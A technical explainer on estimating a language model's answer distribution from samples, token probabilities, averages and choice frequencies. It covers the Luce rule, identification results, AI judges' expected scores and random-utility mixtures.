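# Estimating a language model's answer distribution from samples and averages

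## What an answer distribution is and what an evaluator can observe

A large language model writes text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a model asked the same question a hundred times may answer yes sixty times and no forty times. Some researchers need to know the probability of each answer, either because they use a model to simulate survey respondents and need the right mix of opinions, or because they want to measure how firmly it prefers one option to another. They have to work out these probabilities from whatever data the model or its provider supplies.

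A single reply is a poor guide to those probabilities. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a model for a short biography of an invented historical figure, and most of the characters were named Elara. Someone who read only one biography would not notice the repetition. The researchers also interviewed thirteen colleagues who work with language models, and several described the opposite problem. When they change a prompt and see a different output, they cannot tell whether the change had any effect, because the old prompt might have produced that output too.

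### Tokens and temperature

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. The token probability is the probability that the model gives to one particular next token, in view of the prompt and everything it has written so far. Multiplying the token probabilities along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

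$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Software usually reports the logarithms of these numbers ("logprobs"). Multiplying several hundred fractions can give a result too small for a computer to represent, and adding their logarithms avoids this problem.

Temperature is a setting that changes the token probabilities before the draw. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 move to about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and to about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperatures close to zero, the software draws the most likely token almost every time. Within a single step, temperature can make the probabilities more or less even, but it cannot change their order. Two related settings, top-p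 and top-k, remove unlikely tokens from the draw.

### From texts to answers

An evaluator seldom cares about exact wording, so "Yes", "Yes, it should" and "I think so" usually count as the same answer. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a coin toss. Many different sentences can report that the coin landed on heads, so the paper maps each sentence to heads, tails or "invalid". Such a mapping is a parser, which may be a few lines of code that look for a letter or a second model that classifies the reply.

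With a parser $\varphi$ in hand, the answer distribution has an exact definition. The probability of an answer $a$ is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that the parser maps to $a$:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \varphi(y) = a} P(y \mid x).$$

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) defines the answer distribution this way and adds a symbol for replies that state no valid outcome, so that the probabilities still sum to 1. Refusals need to be counted too, either under that symbol or in a category of their own. Suppose a model says yes in 30% of runs, says no in 10% and declines to answer in 60%. An evaluator who drops the refusals will report 75% yes, which is correct for the runs in which the model answers but badly misleading as a description of the model. The paper also leaves out unparseable replies when scoring a model, but it reports their rate separately, so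 a reader can undo the omission.

The measured distribution therefore depends on the parser. For the same model and prompt, a parser that accepts only the word "yes" on its own gives a different distribution from one that also accepts "I think so", and neither is a mistake.

A common shortcut is to look only at the first token instead of computing the sum. Take the question "Should the town build a new bridge? Answer yes or no." Suppose the model's first token is "Yes" with probability 0.30, "No" with probability 0.45, and "Well" with probability 0.25. Replies that start with "Yes" always mean yes. Replies that start with "No" mean no with probability 0.80, and otherwise continue as "No doubt it should", which means yes. Replies that start with "Well" mean yes with probability 0.84.

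| First token | Probability | Reply amounts to yes | Reply amounts to no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| No | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Well | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The answer distribution is 60% yes. The shortcut takes the first-token probabilities of yes (0.30) and no (0.45), rescales them to sum to 1, and gives 40% yes and 60% no, when the true split is the reverse. These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in real models. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that one older chat model scored 30.2% on a standard knowledge test when graded by first token and 50.8% when graded by its written answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) found the shortcut least trustworthy on sensitive questions, where a refusal is likely.

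Setting the temperature to 0.5 in the bridge example lowers the share of yes from 0.60 to about 0.46, assuming that each reply in the table is determined by just one further token after the first. Sharpening the answer probabilities directly would instead have raised it to about 0.69. The share falls because temperature acts on tokens, and the most likely first token is "No", while the probability of yes is spread over several different replies. So a low temperature need not favour a model's most common answer, and an answer distribution measured at one temperature does not carry over to another. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) raises a similar concern about methods that sharpen the probabilities of complete texts. These methods favour whichever complete text was already likely, even though many different derivations may support the same answer.

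### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out a stretch of reasoning, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. The definition stays the same, but the sum becomes enormous. If $z$ stands for a reasoning text, the probability of answer $a$ is

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, z),$$

where $z$ runs over every text that the model might produce on the way. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, point out that this is a different quantity from the probability that the same model gives to the answer when it responds straight away, and that nobody can compute it exactly, because there are too many reasoning texts to add up.

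Suppose a model answers yes with probability 0.98 after three quarters of its reasoning texts, and with probability 0.06 after the rest. Its answer distribution is then 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.06, or 75% yes. An evaluator who runs the model once and reads the token probability of "yes" at the end will see 0.98 or 0.06. Either number looks like a confident measurement, but both are far from 75% because each is the probability of yes given one particular reasoning text.

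Although the model reasons before it answers, we sum an answer's probability over all the reasoning that could produce it, because for most purposes only the answer matters. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes code, where an ordinary program should not get a tiny probability merely because a very unusual chain of thought produced it.

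Sampling avoids the impossible sum because each fresh run draws a reasoning text with the right probability, so an evaluator can discard the reasoning, parse the answer and count. An evaluator can also sample the reasoning and then read off the probability of the answer that follows. When only one string counts as the answer, this removes the noise from sampling the answer. When many strings count, Zhou and colleagues compare scoring one of those strings, picked at random, with sampling answers and checking them. They prove that sampling has the smaller worst-case variance whenever the chance of an acceptable answer, given the reasoning, is at least one divided by the number of acceptable strings. This condition is easy to meet for open-ended questions, which have many acceptable strings.

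The runs have to start from the question alone, though. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at several points, sample independent continuations from each point and count the parsed answers. In one example, 12 is the most common answer at first, but its share later shifts to 18. Each point gives a proper answer distribution, but for a longer prompt made up of the question and the reasoning so far.

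### What "underlying" can mean

Evaluators often speak of the probabilities "underlying" a model's answers. The word covers at least three quantities.

The narrowest quantity is the answer distribution for one exact prompt, with the model version, the order of the options and all settings held fixed. This is the distribution defined above, and an evaluator can estimate it directly by running the prompt repeatedly.

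People often want to know more broadly how a model answers a question across its possible wordings. This requires an average over wordings, so someone must decide which wordings to include and how much weight to give each. If one phrasing yields 90% yes and another yields 10%, the equally weighted average is 50%, which doesn't describe the model's behaviour under either phrasing. Even a million runs of the first phrasing wouldn't reveal that average. This matters in practice because models can be sensitive to small prompt changes, which Reif and colleagues list among the things that can't be seen in a single output.

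In the strongest sense, a preference is meant to explain the model's choices. It could be a score for each option, where the model tends to pick options with higher scores. Suppose a model chooses tea over coffee in 70% of runs. It may have a mild preference for tea plus some noise, or its reasoning may start from caffeine in 70% of runs and from taste in the other 30%, and reach a firm verdict each time. Both explanations give the same answer distribution for this prompt, 70% tea. They differ only in what they predict for other prompts, such as one that adds hot chocolate to the menu. A preference in this sense is a hypothesis about many prompts, and it requires assumptions that the other two quantities do not.

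### Four kinds of data

Token probabilities are the most detailed data an evaluator can observe, when they are available. If a model's weights are public, anyone can compute the probability of any text, and for short lists of one-word answers this can replace sampling entirely. Commercial services give less access. OpenAI's documentation page *Create chat completion* warns that parameter support varies by model, especially for newer reasoning models. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's user forum reports an error message saying that reasoning models do not support logprobs (log probabilities), although one user still got some from GPT-5.1.

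An evaluator can sample final answers from any model that answers questions, even when its reasoning is hidden. Anthropic's *migration guide*, for example, describes a reasoning field that stays empty unless the developer asks for a summary. However, the evaluator can't always control the sampling settings. A user in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* reports that GPT-5 mini rejects any temperature other than 1, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the service ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for that model. Ignoring a setting is worse than rejecting it, because an evaluator may believe that the samples come from temperature 0.2 when they do not. The amount of reasoning is also a setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do no reasoning by default and more on request. An answer distribution measured at one level of reasoning may not hold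 at another.

An evaluator has only an average when someone has summarised the samples and discarded them. For example, a published evaluation may give only a mean rating. In choice experiments, the average choice is the mean of the options that a model picked from a menu of numbers or vectors.

Stated distributions are percentages that the model writes when someone asks how answers are distributed. They are easy to collect, but they depend heavily on the exact question. Wagner and Abend imagine a coin with a known bias towards heads. A model asked to predict the toss does best by always saying heads, while a model asked for the chance of heads should give the coin's actual bias. Both outputs are right even though they differ, so a gap between stated percentages and sampled answers is not by itself a fault. This argument concerns ideal models. Real models can fail at the simpler task of drawing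 from a distribution given in the prompt. When Arabi and colleagues specified a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, a small model put probability 0.678 on heads.

### Estimation and identification

An evaluator may be unable to determine an answer distribution for two different reasons. The first is too little data. With 100 runs of the bridge question, the observed share of yes answers will typically miss the true 60% by about five percentage points, and with 10,000 runs by about half a point. More data of the same kind solves this estimation problem.

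The other is an identification problem. A quantity is identified if an unlimited amount of a given kind of data would determine it uniquely. If two different distributions would produce exactly the same data, collecting more of it cannot tell them apart. The first-token probabilities in the bridge example have no sampling error, but they are compatible with any share of yes because they carry no information about how the replies continue.

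Different answer distributions can also share the same summary statistic. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove this for entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. On a yes-or-no question, a model that says yes 90% of the time has the same entropy as one that says no 90% of the time, so an evaluator who records only the entropy can't tell which answer the model gives more often.

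The most common case is the plain average. Suppose a model repeatedly rates an essay on a scale from 1 to 5, and the evaluator keeps only the mean, which is 3. The model may have given a 3 every time, given a 1 in half the runs and a 5 in the other half, or used all five ratings equally often. Averaging another million ratings would give a more precise mean but would not tell these distributions apart, whereas a tally of the individual ratings from a few hundred runs would. The mean does rule out some distributions, such as any in which every rating is a 4 or a 5.

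## Mathematical results: what an average score reveals

How much a mean reveals about the answer distribution depends on the possible answers. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, a mean of 0.6 can only come from 60% yes and 40% no. If "unsure" is added as a third answer worth 0.5, the same mean could also come from a model that answers "unsure" in 80% of runs and yes in the other 20%.

### When a mean fixes the distribution

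Affine independence distinguishes these cases. An affine combination of points is a weighted sum whose weights, some of which may be negative, add up to 1. Points are affinely independent if none of them is an affine combination of the others. Any two different numbers are affinely independent, but three numbers never are. For example, 3 is half of 1 plus half of 5. In a plane, the corners of a triangle are affinely independent, but no four points are. In $n$ dimensions, at most $n+1$ points can be affinely independent.

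If the options on a menu are affinely independent, the mean identifies the distribution. Suppose that two distributions $p$ and $q$ over options $x_1, \dots, x_k$ have the same mean, and let $c_i = p_i - q_i$. Then

$$\sum_i c_i = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i = 0.$$

If some $c_j$ were not zero, we could divide by it to get $x_j = \sum_{i \neq j} (-c_i/c_j)\, x_i$, where the weights add up to 1. Then $x_j$ would be an affine combination of the other options, which affine independence rules out. So every $c_i$ is zero and the distributions are the same.

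If the options are not affinely independent, some list of numbers $c_i$, not all zero, satisfies both equations. Adding a small multiple of the $c_i$ to any distribution that gives every option a positive probability produces a different distribution with the same mean. Only a mean at the edge of the possible values can determine the distribution. For example, a mean of 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 requires every rating to be a 5.

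If the mean on that scale is 3, the probability of the answer 3 can be anything from 0 to 1. If a model answers 3 with probability $q$ and splits the remaining probability evenly between 1 and 5, the mean is $3q + (1-q)(1+5)/2 = 3$ for every $q$.

A mean of 4.8 is far more informative. Here it helps to look at how far ratings fall short of 5, which is 0.2 on average. Let $r$ be the probability of a rating below 5. Each such rating falls short by at least 1 and at most 4, so

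$$r \le 0.2 \le 4r,$$

which puts $r$ between 0.05 and 0.20 and the probability of a 5 between 0.80 and 0.95. Both ends are possible. A model that answers 5 in 80% of runs and 4 in the rest has a mean of 4.8, and so does one that answers 5 in 95% of runs and 1 in the rest. The same argument works for any scale from 1 to $K$. With mean $m$, the probability of the top score is at most $1 - (K-m)/(K-1)$, and at least $1-(K-m)$ or zero, whichever is larger.

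An evaluator can preserve the full distribution of scores by averaging something other than the raw scores. One-hot coding replaces each score with a list of zeros and a single 1 that marks the score's position, so a rating of 4 out of 5 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). These lists are affinely independent, and their mean is the list of the five frequencies. The evaluator can instead record the averages of the score, its square, its cube and so on. For $k$ different scores, the first $k-1$ of these moments are enough, because together with the rule that probabilities sum to 1 they give $k$ linear equations in $k$ unknowns, which always have exactly one solution. For example, with scores 1, 3 and 5 and a mean of 3, the average square is $13 - 4q$, where $q$ is the probability of a 3, so knowing the average square gives $q$ and then the other two probabilities. But on a five-point scale, the four moments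 take as much space as four frequencies, and a tally is easier to read.

### Average choice and the Luce rule

Means from several menus can reveal more than the mean from one. Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2018), in *On path independent stochastic choice*, study a chooser whose average choice is known for every finite menu but whose choice frequencies are unknown. One reason they give for using averages is that they take fewer numbers to describe. A restaurant with $n$ dishes allows $2^n$ different meals, so the full distribution of orders takes $2^n - 1$ numbers, or 1,023 for ten dishes. The average order takes only ten, the share of diners who order each dish. But it doesn't show which dishes are ordered together. If half the diners order a burger and half order fries, every diner may be ordering exactly one of the two, or half may be ordering both and the other half neither.

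The paper concentrates on the Luce rule, under which each option $x$ has a fixed positive weight $u(x)$ and the probability of choosing it from a menu $A$ is

$$\rho(x, A) = \frac{u(x)}{\sum_{y \in A} u(y)}.$$

Only the ratios of the weights matter, since doubling every weight leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The rule implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ are $u(x)/u(y)$ on every menu that contains both. R. Duncan Luce showed the converse in 1959: choice frequencies with this property must follow his rule.

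Under the Luce rule, menus of two options are enough to find all the weights. The mean $m$ of the choices from a pair $\{x, y\}$ satisfies $m\,(u(x) + u(y)) = u(x)\,x + u(y)\,y$, and rearranging gives

$$\frac{u(x)}{u(y)} = \frac{m - y}{x - m}.$$

The closer the mean $m$ is to $x$, the greater the weight of $x$. If the options are vectors, the distances from $m$ to the two options give the same ratio.

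Suppose a model chooses among the scores 1, 3 and 5 with weights in the proportion 1:2:1. The pair means and the ratios that follow from them are:

| Menu | Mean choice | Calculation | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 7/3 | (7/3 − 3) / (1 − 7/3) | u(1)/u(3) = 1/2 |
| 3 and 5 | 11/3 | (11/3 − 5) / (3 − 11/3) | u(3)/u(5) = 2 |
| 1 and 5 | 3 | (3 − 5) / (1 − 3) | u(1)/u(5) = 1 |

The three means give weights in the proportion 1:2:1. On the full menu, the Luce rule then predicts probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, again with a mean of 3. Ahn and colleagues can claim that averaging loses no information under the Luce rule, in the sense that average choices determine the weights up to a common factor, as complete frequencies do.

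### Which averages fit the rule

All of this assumes the Luce rule, which an evaluator would want to test. The paper's main result describes exactly which average choices some Luce rule could have produced. The central condition, partial path independence, is that if a menu is split into two parts with no option in common, the average choice from the whole menu must lie on the straight line between the average choices from the parts. The Luce rule meets this condition because the whole menu's average is the mean of the parts' averages, weighted by each part's total weight. In the example, the menu {1, 3} has total weight 3 and mean 7/3, and the option 5 has weight 1, so the full menu has mean (3 × 7/3 + 1 × 5)/4 = 3.

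The word "partial" distinguishes this condition from an older one by the economist Charles Plott. Plott's condition, applied to averages, requires that replacing part of a menu with another menu of the same average leaves the overall average unchanged. The Luce rule violates this. For example, with equal weights, the menu {1, 3} and the single option 2 both have mean 2, but adding the option 5 raises the first mean to 3 and the second to 3.5, because 5 is averaged with two options in the first case and only one in the second. Other economists had already shown that no continuous average choice satisfies Plott's condition.

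Ahn and colleagues add two further conditions. Interiority requires every option to have some weight in the average, which rules out options that the chooser never picks. Continuity requires that replacing one option with a very similar one moves the average only slightly. They prove that an average choice satisfies these conditions and partial path independence if and only if it comes from a Luce rule with continuous weights. The theorem requires the options to fill a region of at least two dimensions.

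The proof builds the weights from small menus and then shows that they determine the averages for large menus. The average for each pair of options gives the ratio of their weights. For three options at the corners of a triangle, the average identifies the three probabilities, and partial path independence forces the odds between any two corners to match their odds as a pair. If the three options lie on one line, the proof moves one of them slightly off the line, applies the triangle argument, and uses continuity to extend the result as the option moves back.

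For a larger menu, the proof picks two options $x$ and $y$ at the ends of one outer edge. The average for the whole menu must lie on the segment from $x$ to the average for the menu without $x$, and also on the segment from $y$ to the average for the menu without $y$. These segments cross at a single point, so the averages for smaller menus determine the average for the larger one. The Luce rule built from the pairs satisfies the same conditions, so it gives the same point. Repeating this step extends the result to menus of every size.

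Because the theorem concerns averages, a model can pass the test without following the Luce rule. For example, with the earlier scores of 1, 3 and 5, a model could follow the weights 1:2:1 on every pair but answer with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 on the full menu. Its mean on the full menu would be 0.4 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 3, as the Luce rule predicts, so all the averages would agree with the rule. But the odds of 1 against 3 would be 1:2 in the pair and 2:1 on the full menu, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. A tally of the answers would reveal the violation, and so would the average squared score, which would be 12.2 instead of the 11 predicted by the Luce rule.

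Adding dimensions does not cure this for large menus. Four options at the corners of a square have the same average whether the model picks all four equally often or only ever picks two opposite corners. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge the general point themselves: when a menu is not affinely independent, several sets of frequencies fit the same average, so passing their test is "not generally informative" about independence of irrelevant alternatives. (They put the limit at $n$ options in $n$ dimensions, but the triangles in their own proof show that $n+1$ is right.)

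### Scores on a single line

The theorem doesn't apply to ratings, because all the scores on a scale lie on one line. Partial path independence requires an average to lie on two segments at once. In a plane, these segments cross at a point, but on a line they usually overlap along a whole interval. The proof also requires moving a score slightly off the line, which is impossible with ratings.

*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) shows that the condition does not guarantee fixed weights when all outcomes lie on one line. The result covers any rule that assigns an outcome to each group of items, such as a forecast to each set of models. The paper's strict weighted averaging axiom requires the outcome for two disjoint groups together to lie strictly between the groups' separate outcomes. If the outcomes do not all lie on one line, the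 axiom holds exactly when fixed positive weights exist, and the weights are unique up to a common factor. This version does not require continuity.

Their Example 3 has three options, at 0, 1/2 and 1. The average is 1/4 for the first two, 3/4 for the last two, 3/8 for the outer two and 7/16 for all three. Every combination satisfies the axiom. For instance, 7/16 lies between 3/8, the average of the outer options, and 1/2, the middle option. But no single set of weights can produce all these averages. By the pair formula, the averages for the first two and the last two imply that all three options have equal weight, while the average for the outer two implies that the first option has 5/3 times the weight of the last.

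The example suggests a check for anyone who has pair means. For any three options, the ratios must multiply consistently:

$$\frac{u(x)}{u(y)} \times \frac{u(y)}{u(z)} = \frac{u(x)}{u(z)}.$$

The scores with weights 1:2:1 pass the check because 1/2 × 2 = 1, but Example 3 fails because 1 × 1 is not 5/3. A five-point scale has ten pairs. Four pairs that share one reference score set the weights, and the other six test them. Real data will pass only up to sampling error. Averages are enough for this check because two different options are always affinely independent, so the mean of a pair determines its exact frequencies. For larger menus, the observed mean must be compared separately with the mean that the weights predict. When the options lie on a line, even a perfect match doesn't rule out a different distribution with the same mean, as in the 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 example.

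Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also relax the axiom so that an average may equal the average of one part. This covers a chooser that never picks an option while a better one is available. Under a slightly stronger condition on the outcomes, such a rule consists of a ranking and a set of weights. The top-ranked options on the menu share all the probability in proportion to their weights. When the two options in a pair differ in rank, the mean equals one of them, and the weight formula gives zero or requires dividing by zero.

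### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to the Luce rule concerns near-identical options. Suppose a commuter takes a blue bus or a taxi with equal probability, and a red bus then starts on the same route. If all three options have equal weight, the Luce rule gives each a probability of one third, so the commuter now takes a bus two times out of three. But someone indifferent to the colour of buses would presumably still take the taxi half the time and split the other half between the buses. The odds of blue bus against taxi would then fall from 1:1 to 1:2, whereas the Luce rule keeps them at 1:1. Ahn and colleagues trace the objection to Gérard Debreu and Amos Tversky. Debreu's 1960 example used two recordings of one Beethoven symphony and a suite by Debussy. The same problem can arise when an evaluator offers a language model two paraphrases of one answer on the same menu.

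An average score can distinguish the indifferent commuter from one who follows the Luce rule. If each bus scores 0 and the taxi scores 1, the average is the taxi's share of choices, which is one half for the indifferent commuter and one third under the Luce rule. The example also shows why the theorem has only a limited continuity condition. If the red bus gradually becomes bluer, the Luce average stays at one third until the two buses become a single option, then jumps to one half. The paper's condition therefore compares only menus on which the options stay distinct.

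Models that randomly rank the options for each choice can account for the indifferent commuter, but Ahn and colleagues note that these models generally violate partial path independence.

### Are averages easier to estimate than ratios?

Ahn and colleagues also recommend average choice on statistical grounds. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a condition on ratios of probabilities, and ratios are hard to estimate when one option is rare. If a model picks an option with probability 0.01, there is a 37% chance that the option will not appear in 100 runs, and the ratio is then undefined. Luce thought that a reliable test of the condition would take several thousand observations. The variance of the average, by contrast, cannot exceed a bound set by the scores.

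The paper supports this with a formula for the variance of the ratio in large samples, but the printed formula, $2p_x^2/p_y^2$, is wrong. Let $\hat p_x$ and $\hat p_y$ be the observed shares of two options in $k$ independent runs. For large $k$, the variance of $\log \hat p_x$ is about $(1-p_x)/(k p_x)$, the variance of $\log \hat p_y$ has the same form, and their covariance is about $-1/k$. The variance of the difference of the logarithms is therefore

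$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1-p_x}{p_x} + \frac{1-p_y}{p_y} + 2\right) = \frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1}{p_x} + \frac{1}{p_y}\right).$$

Multiplying by the square of the ratio turns this into the variance of the ratio itself:

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{\hat p_x}{\hat p_y}\right) \approx \frac{1}{k}\,\frac{p_x^2}{p_y^2}\left(\frac{1}{p_x} + \frac{1}{p_y}\right).$$

The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the last bracket is at least 4 and the true variance is at least twice the printed one. The paper's argument still holds despite this error, because it only requires the variance of the ratio to grow without limit.

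The advantage disappears when an evaluator uses averages to find weights. Suppose a model chooses between the scores 5 and 1 and picks 5 with probability 0.95. After 1,000 runs, the mean choice is about 4.8 with a standard error of about 0.03, which looks precise. But putting this mean into the pair formula gives a weight ratio of about 19 with a standard error of about 2.8. For a pair with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the variance of the ratio is $p/(1-p)^3$ divided by the number of runs. This variance is the same whether the evaluator starts from the mean or from the frequencies, because for two options they contain the same information.

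We can also test the Luce rule without ratios. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the probability of $x$ in the pair times the probability of $y$ on the larger menu equals the probability of $y$ in the pair times the probability of $x$ on the larger menu. Both products stay between 0 and 1, so the variance of their difference is also bounded.

A small variance also helps little if the statistic cannot detect the failure. In the 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 example, the average would not show a problem after any number of runs. If we compare frequencies instead, 100 runs of the pair and 100 of the full menu would typically give log odds about four standard errors apart.

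### AI judges that report an expected score

The most common use of averaged answers is probably the AI judge, a language model that rates the output of other models. Many systems report the judge's expected score, which is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. These probabilities can come from the judge's token probabilities. Where those are unavailable, systems can estimate the expected score by averaging sampled ratings. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes taking eight ratings of each response and preferring the response with the highest mean. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judge models rated each response ten times at temperature 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score.

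The pair formula cannot recover a judge's distribution from its expected score. The formula requires the judge's mean when only two scores are allowed, and restricting the judge to 1 or 5 changes the scale, because the judge must then give a middling essay one of the extremes. A single expected score on the five-point scale gives one equation for four unknown probabilities.

The mean nevertheless works well for deciding which of two responses is better. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared it with the mode, the judge's most likely score. They tested four judges on pairs of responses with known human preferences, and the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. They also tried summaries that use the whole distribution. One lowers each mean according to how far ratings tend to fall below it. Another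 picks the response more likely to get the higher rating when one rating of each is drawn at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ratings from 1 to 9 without written reasoning.

| Judge and test set | Mode | Mean | Mean lowered for risk | Chance of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
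| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 72.2 | 79.3 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 71.9 | 81.5 | 81.4 | 81.4 |

Using the mean instead of the mode gains between 2.7 and 9.6 points, while using the rest of the distribution adds almost nothing more. Ties explain most of the gain. On RewardBench, both responses had the same mode in 17% of cases for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and in those cases the better response still had the higher mean about 70% of the time.

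Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that judges spread their ratings less after writing out their reasoning. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039. But the researchers read the score probabilities after a single reasoning text, generated by always taking the most likely token, so the judge's full answer distribution may be wider than 0.039 suggests.

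*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured consistency rather than accuracy, counting how often a judge's scores for two responses conflict with its verdict when it compares them directly. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, replacing whole-number scores with expected scores on a finer scale cut conflicts from 23.32% to 14.89%. An earlier, simpler probability-weighted score gave 15.77%. Part of the drop follows from how conflicts are defined, because equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison names a winner, and expected scores are rarely equal. With three smaller judges across eight kinds of task, the drop was smaller, from 23.32% to 20.63%, and conflicts rose slightly on mathematics.

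The paper attributes the improvement to "information preservation" and describes its score as preserving the full entropy of the judgement. The supporting theorem compares two distributions over the same two scores. Two scores are affinely independent, so different distributions over them have different means. With a third score the claim fails, because distributions with the same mean can then have very different entropies. The printed scoring formula also has a problem, because it exponentiates the probabilities themselves before rescaling them. In the paper's example, a judge gives 62% to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4, so the expected score is 3.38, but the printed formula would yield about 3.07. The accompanying text describes converting the probabilities to logits first, which may be what the software does.

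A judge's expected score also depends on the rating scale. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five score ranges, from 1–3 up to 1–100, in 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each range was best at least once. In most runs, expected scores agreed with human ratings better than the most likely scores did. The paper's method combines the full distributions of six judges before computing a score, with weights that vary from one example to the next. It reached a rank correlation of 0.383 with human ratings, against 0.304 for equal weights. Both versions use full distributions, so this difference measures the benefit of the weighting. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found that the choice of scale systematically changes judges' scores, with some of the largest deviations on narrow scales and on scales with a shifted starting point.

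Expected scores are much weaker evidence of how opinions are spread. As Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) point out in *Human-Residual Steering*, matching average human ratings does not show that a judge reproduces the disagreement among people. They compared a judge's rating probabilities with the ratings of individual human annotators on 14 benchmarks, using Jensen–Shannon distance, which on their scale runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. An unmodified 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 0.565. A small correction to the model's internal activations, trained on individual ratings, reduced this to 0.352.

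Sometimes researchers guess the human distribution from an average. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures how closely a judge's score probabilities match the true ones, but several of its datasets supply only a single reference value for each item. The paper turns a reference score of 3.7 into a probability of 0.3 for 3 and 0.7 for 4, which is the narrowest distribution with this mean. Annotators who gave a 5 in 67.5% of cases and a 1 in the rest would also average 3.7, but a judge that reproduced their split would score badly against the paper's reference.

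The gap matters when a decision depends on a cut-off. If a response needs a rating of 4 or more to pass, a judge with a mean rating of 3 might never pass it, or might pass it in up to two thirds of runs if it answers 4 in those runs and 1 in the rest. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) proposes that evaluations which aggregate judge scores also report the full distribution and how often scores cross each of several thresholds.

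## Mathematical results: when choice frequencies hide a mixture

A full tally of choices avoids the problems of averages, but it may not show how the model chose. Even if an evaluator knows exactly how often a model picks each option from every possible menu, those frequencies may fit both a model with one set of mild preferences and a model with firm preferences that change from run to run.

### Random orderings

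The random utility model describes a chooser with changing preferences. In each run, the chooser draws an ordering of all the options at random, from best to worst, and picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. If $\nu(\succ)$ is the probability of drawing the ordering $\succ$, the probability of choosing $x$ from menu $A$ is

$$\rho(x, A) = \sum_{\succ \,:\, x \text{ is best in } A} \nu(\succ).$$

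Some papers use the name only for one scale of scores with independent noise added to each score. Under the broad definition, adding an option can never raise the share of an option already on the menu, because any ordering that ranks $x$ first on the larger menu also ranks it first on the smaller one. For a language model, the draw might be the line of reasoning a run happens to take.

The Luce rule from the previous section is a special case. Suppose a chooser draws an ordering for each choice by picking the top option with probability proportional to the weights, then picking each next option from those remaining in the same way. If it always chooses the highest-ranked option on the menu, its choice frequencies will follow the Luce rule on every menu. So even perfect agreement with the rule doesn't show that a model is ever undecided within a run.

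Pairs alone reveal little about the orderings. Compare a model that follows the ordering ABC in half its runs and CBA in the other half with a model that splits its runs between ACB and BCA:

| Menu | Half ABC, half CBA | Half ACB, half BCA |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A 50%, B 50% | A 50%, B 50% |
| A, C | A 50%, C 50% | A 50%, C 50% |
| B, C | B 50%, C 50% | B 50%, C 50% |
| A, B, C | A 50%, C 50% | A 50%, B 50% |

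Only the menu of three separates them. With three options, the full menu and the pairs together always determine the probabilities of all six orderings. B beats C either because B is the best of the three or because the ordering is ABC, so

$$\nu(ABC) = \rho(B, \{B,C\}) - \rho(B, \{A,B,C\}).$$

This gives 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 for the model that uses ABC and CBA, and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for the other. The same subtraction works for the remaining orderings.

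With four options, even choice frequencies from every menu may not be enough to identify the mixture of orderings. Suppose one model splits its runs evenly between abcd and badc, and another splits them evenly between abdc and bacd. All four orderings place a and b above c and d. On any menu with both a and b, each model therefore picks a in half its runs and b in the other half. If the menu has only one of the two, both models always pick it. On the remaining menu, {c, d}, each model picks each option half the time, so the two models have the same choice frequencies on every menu.

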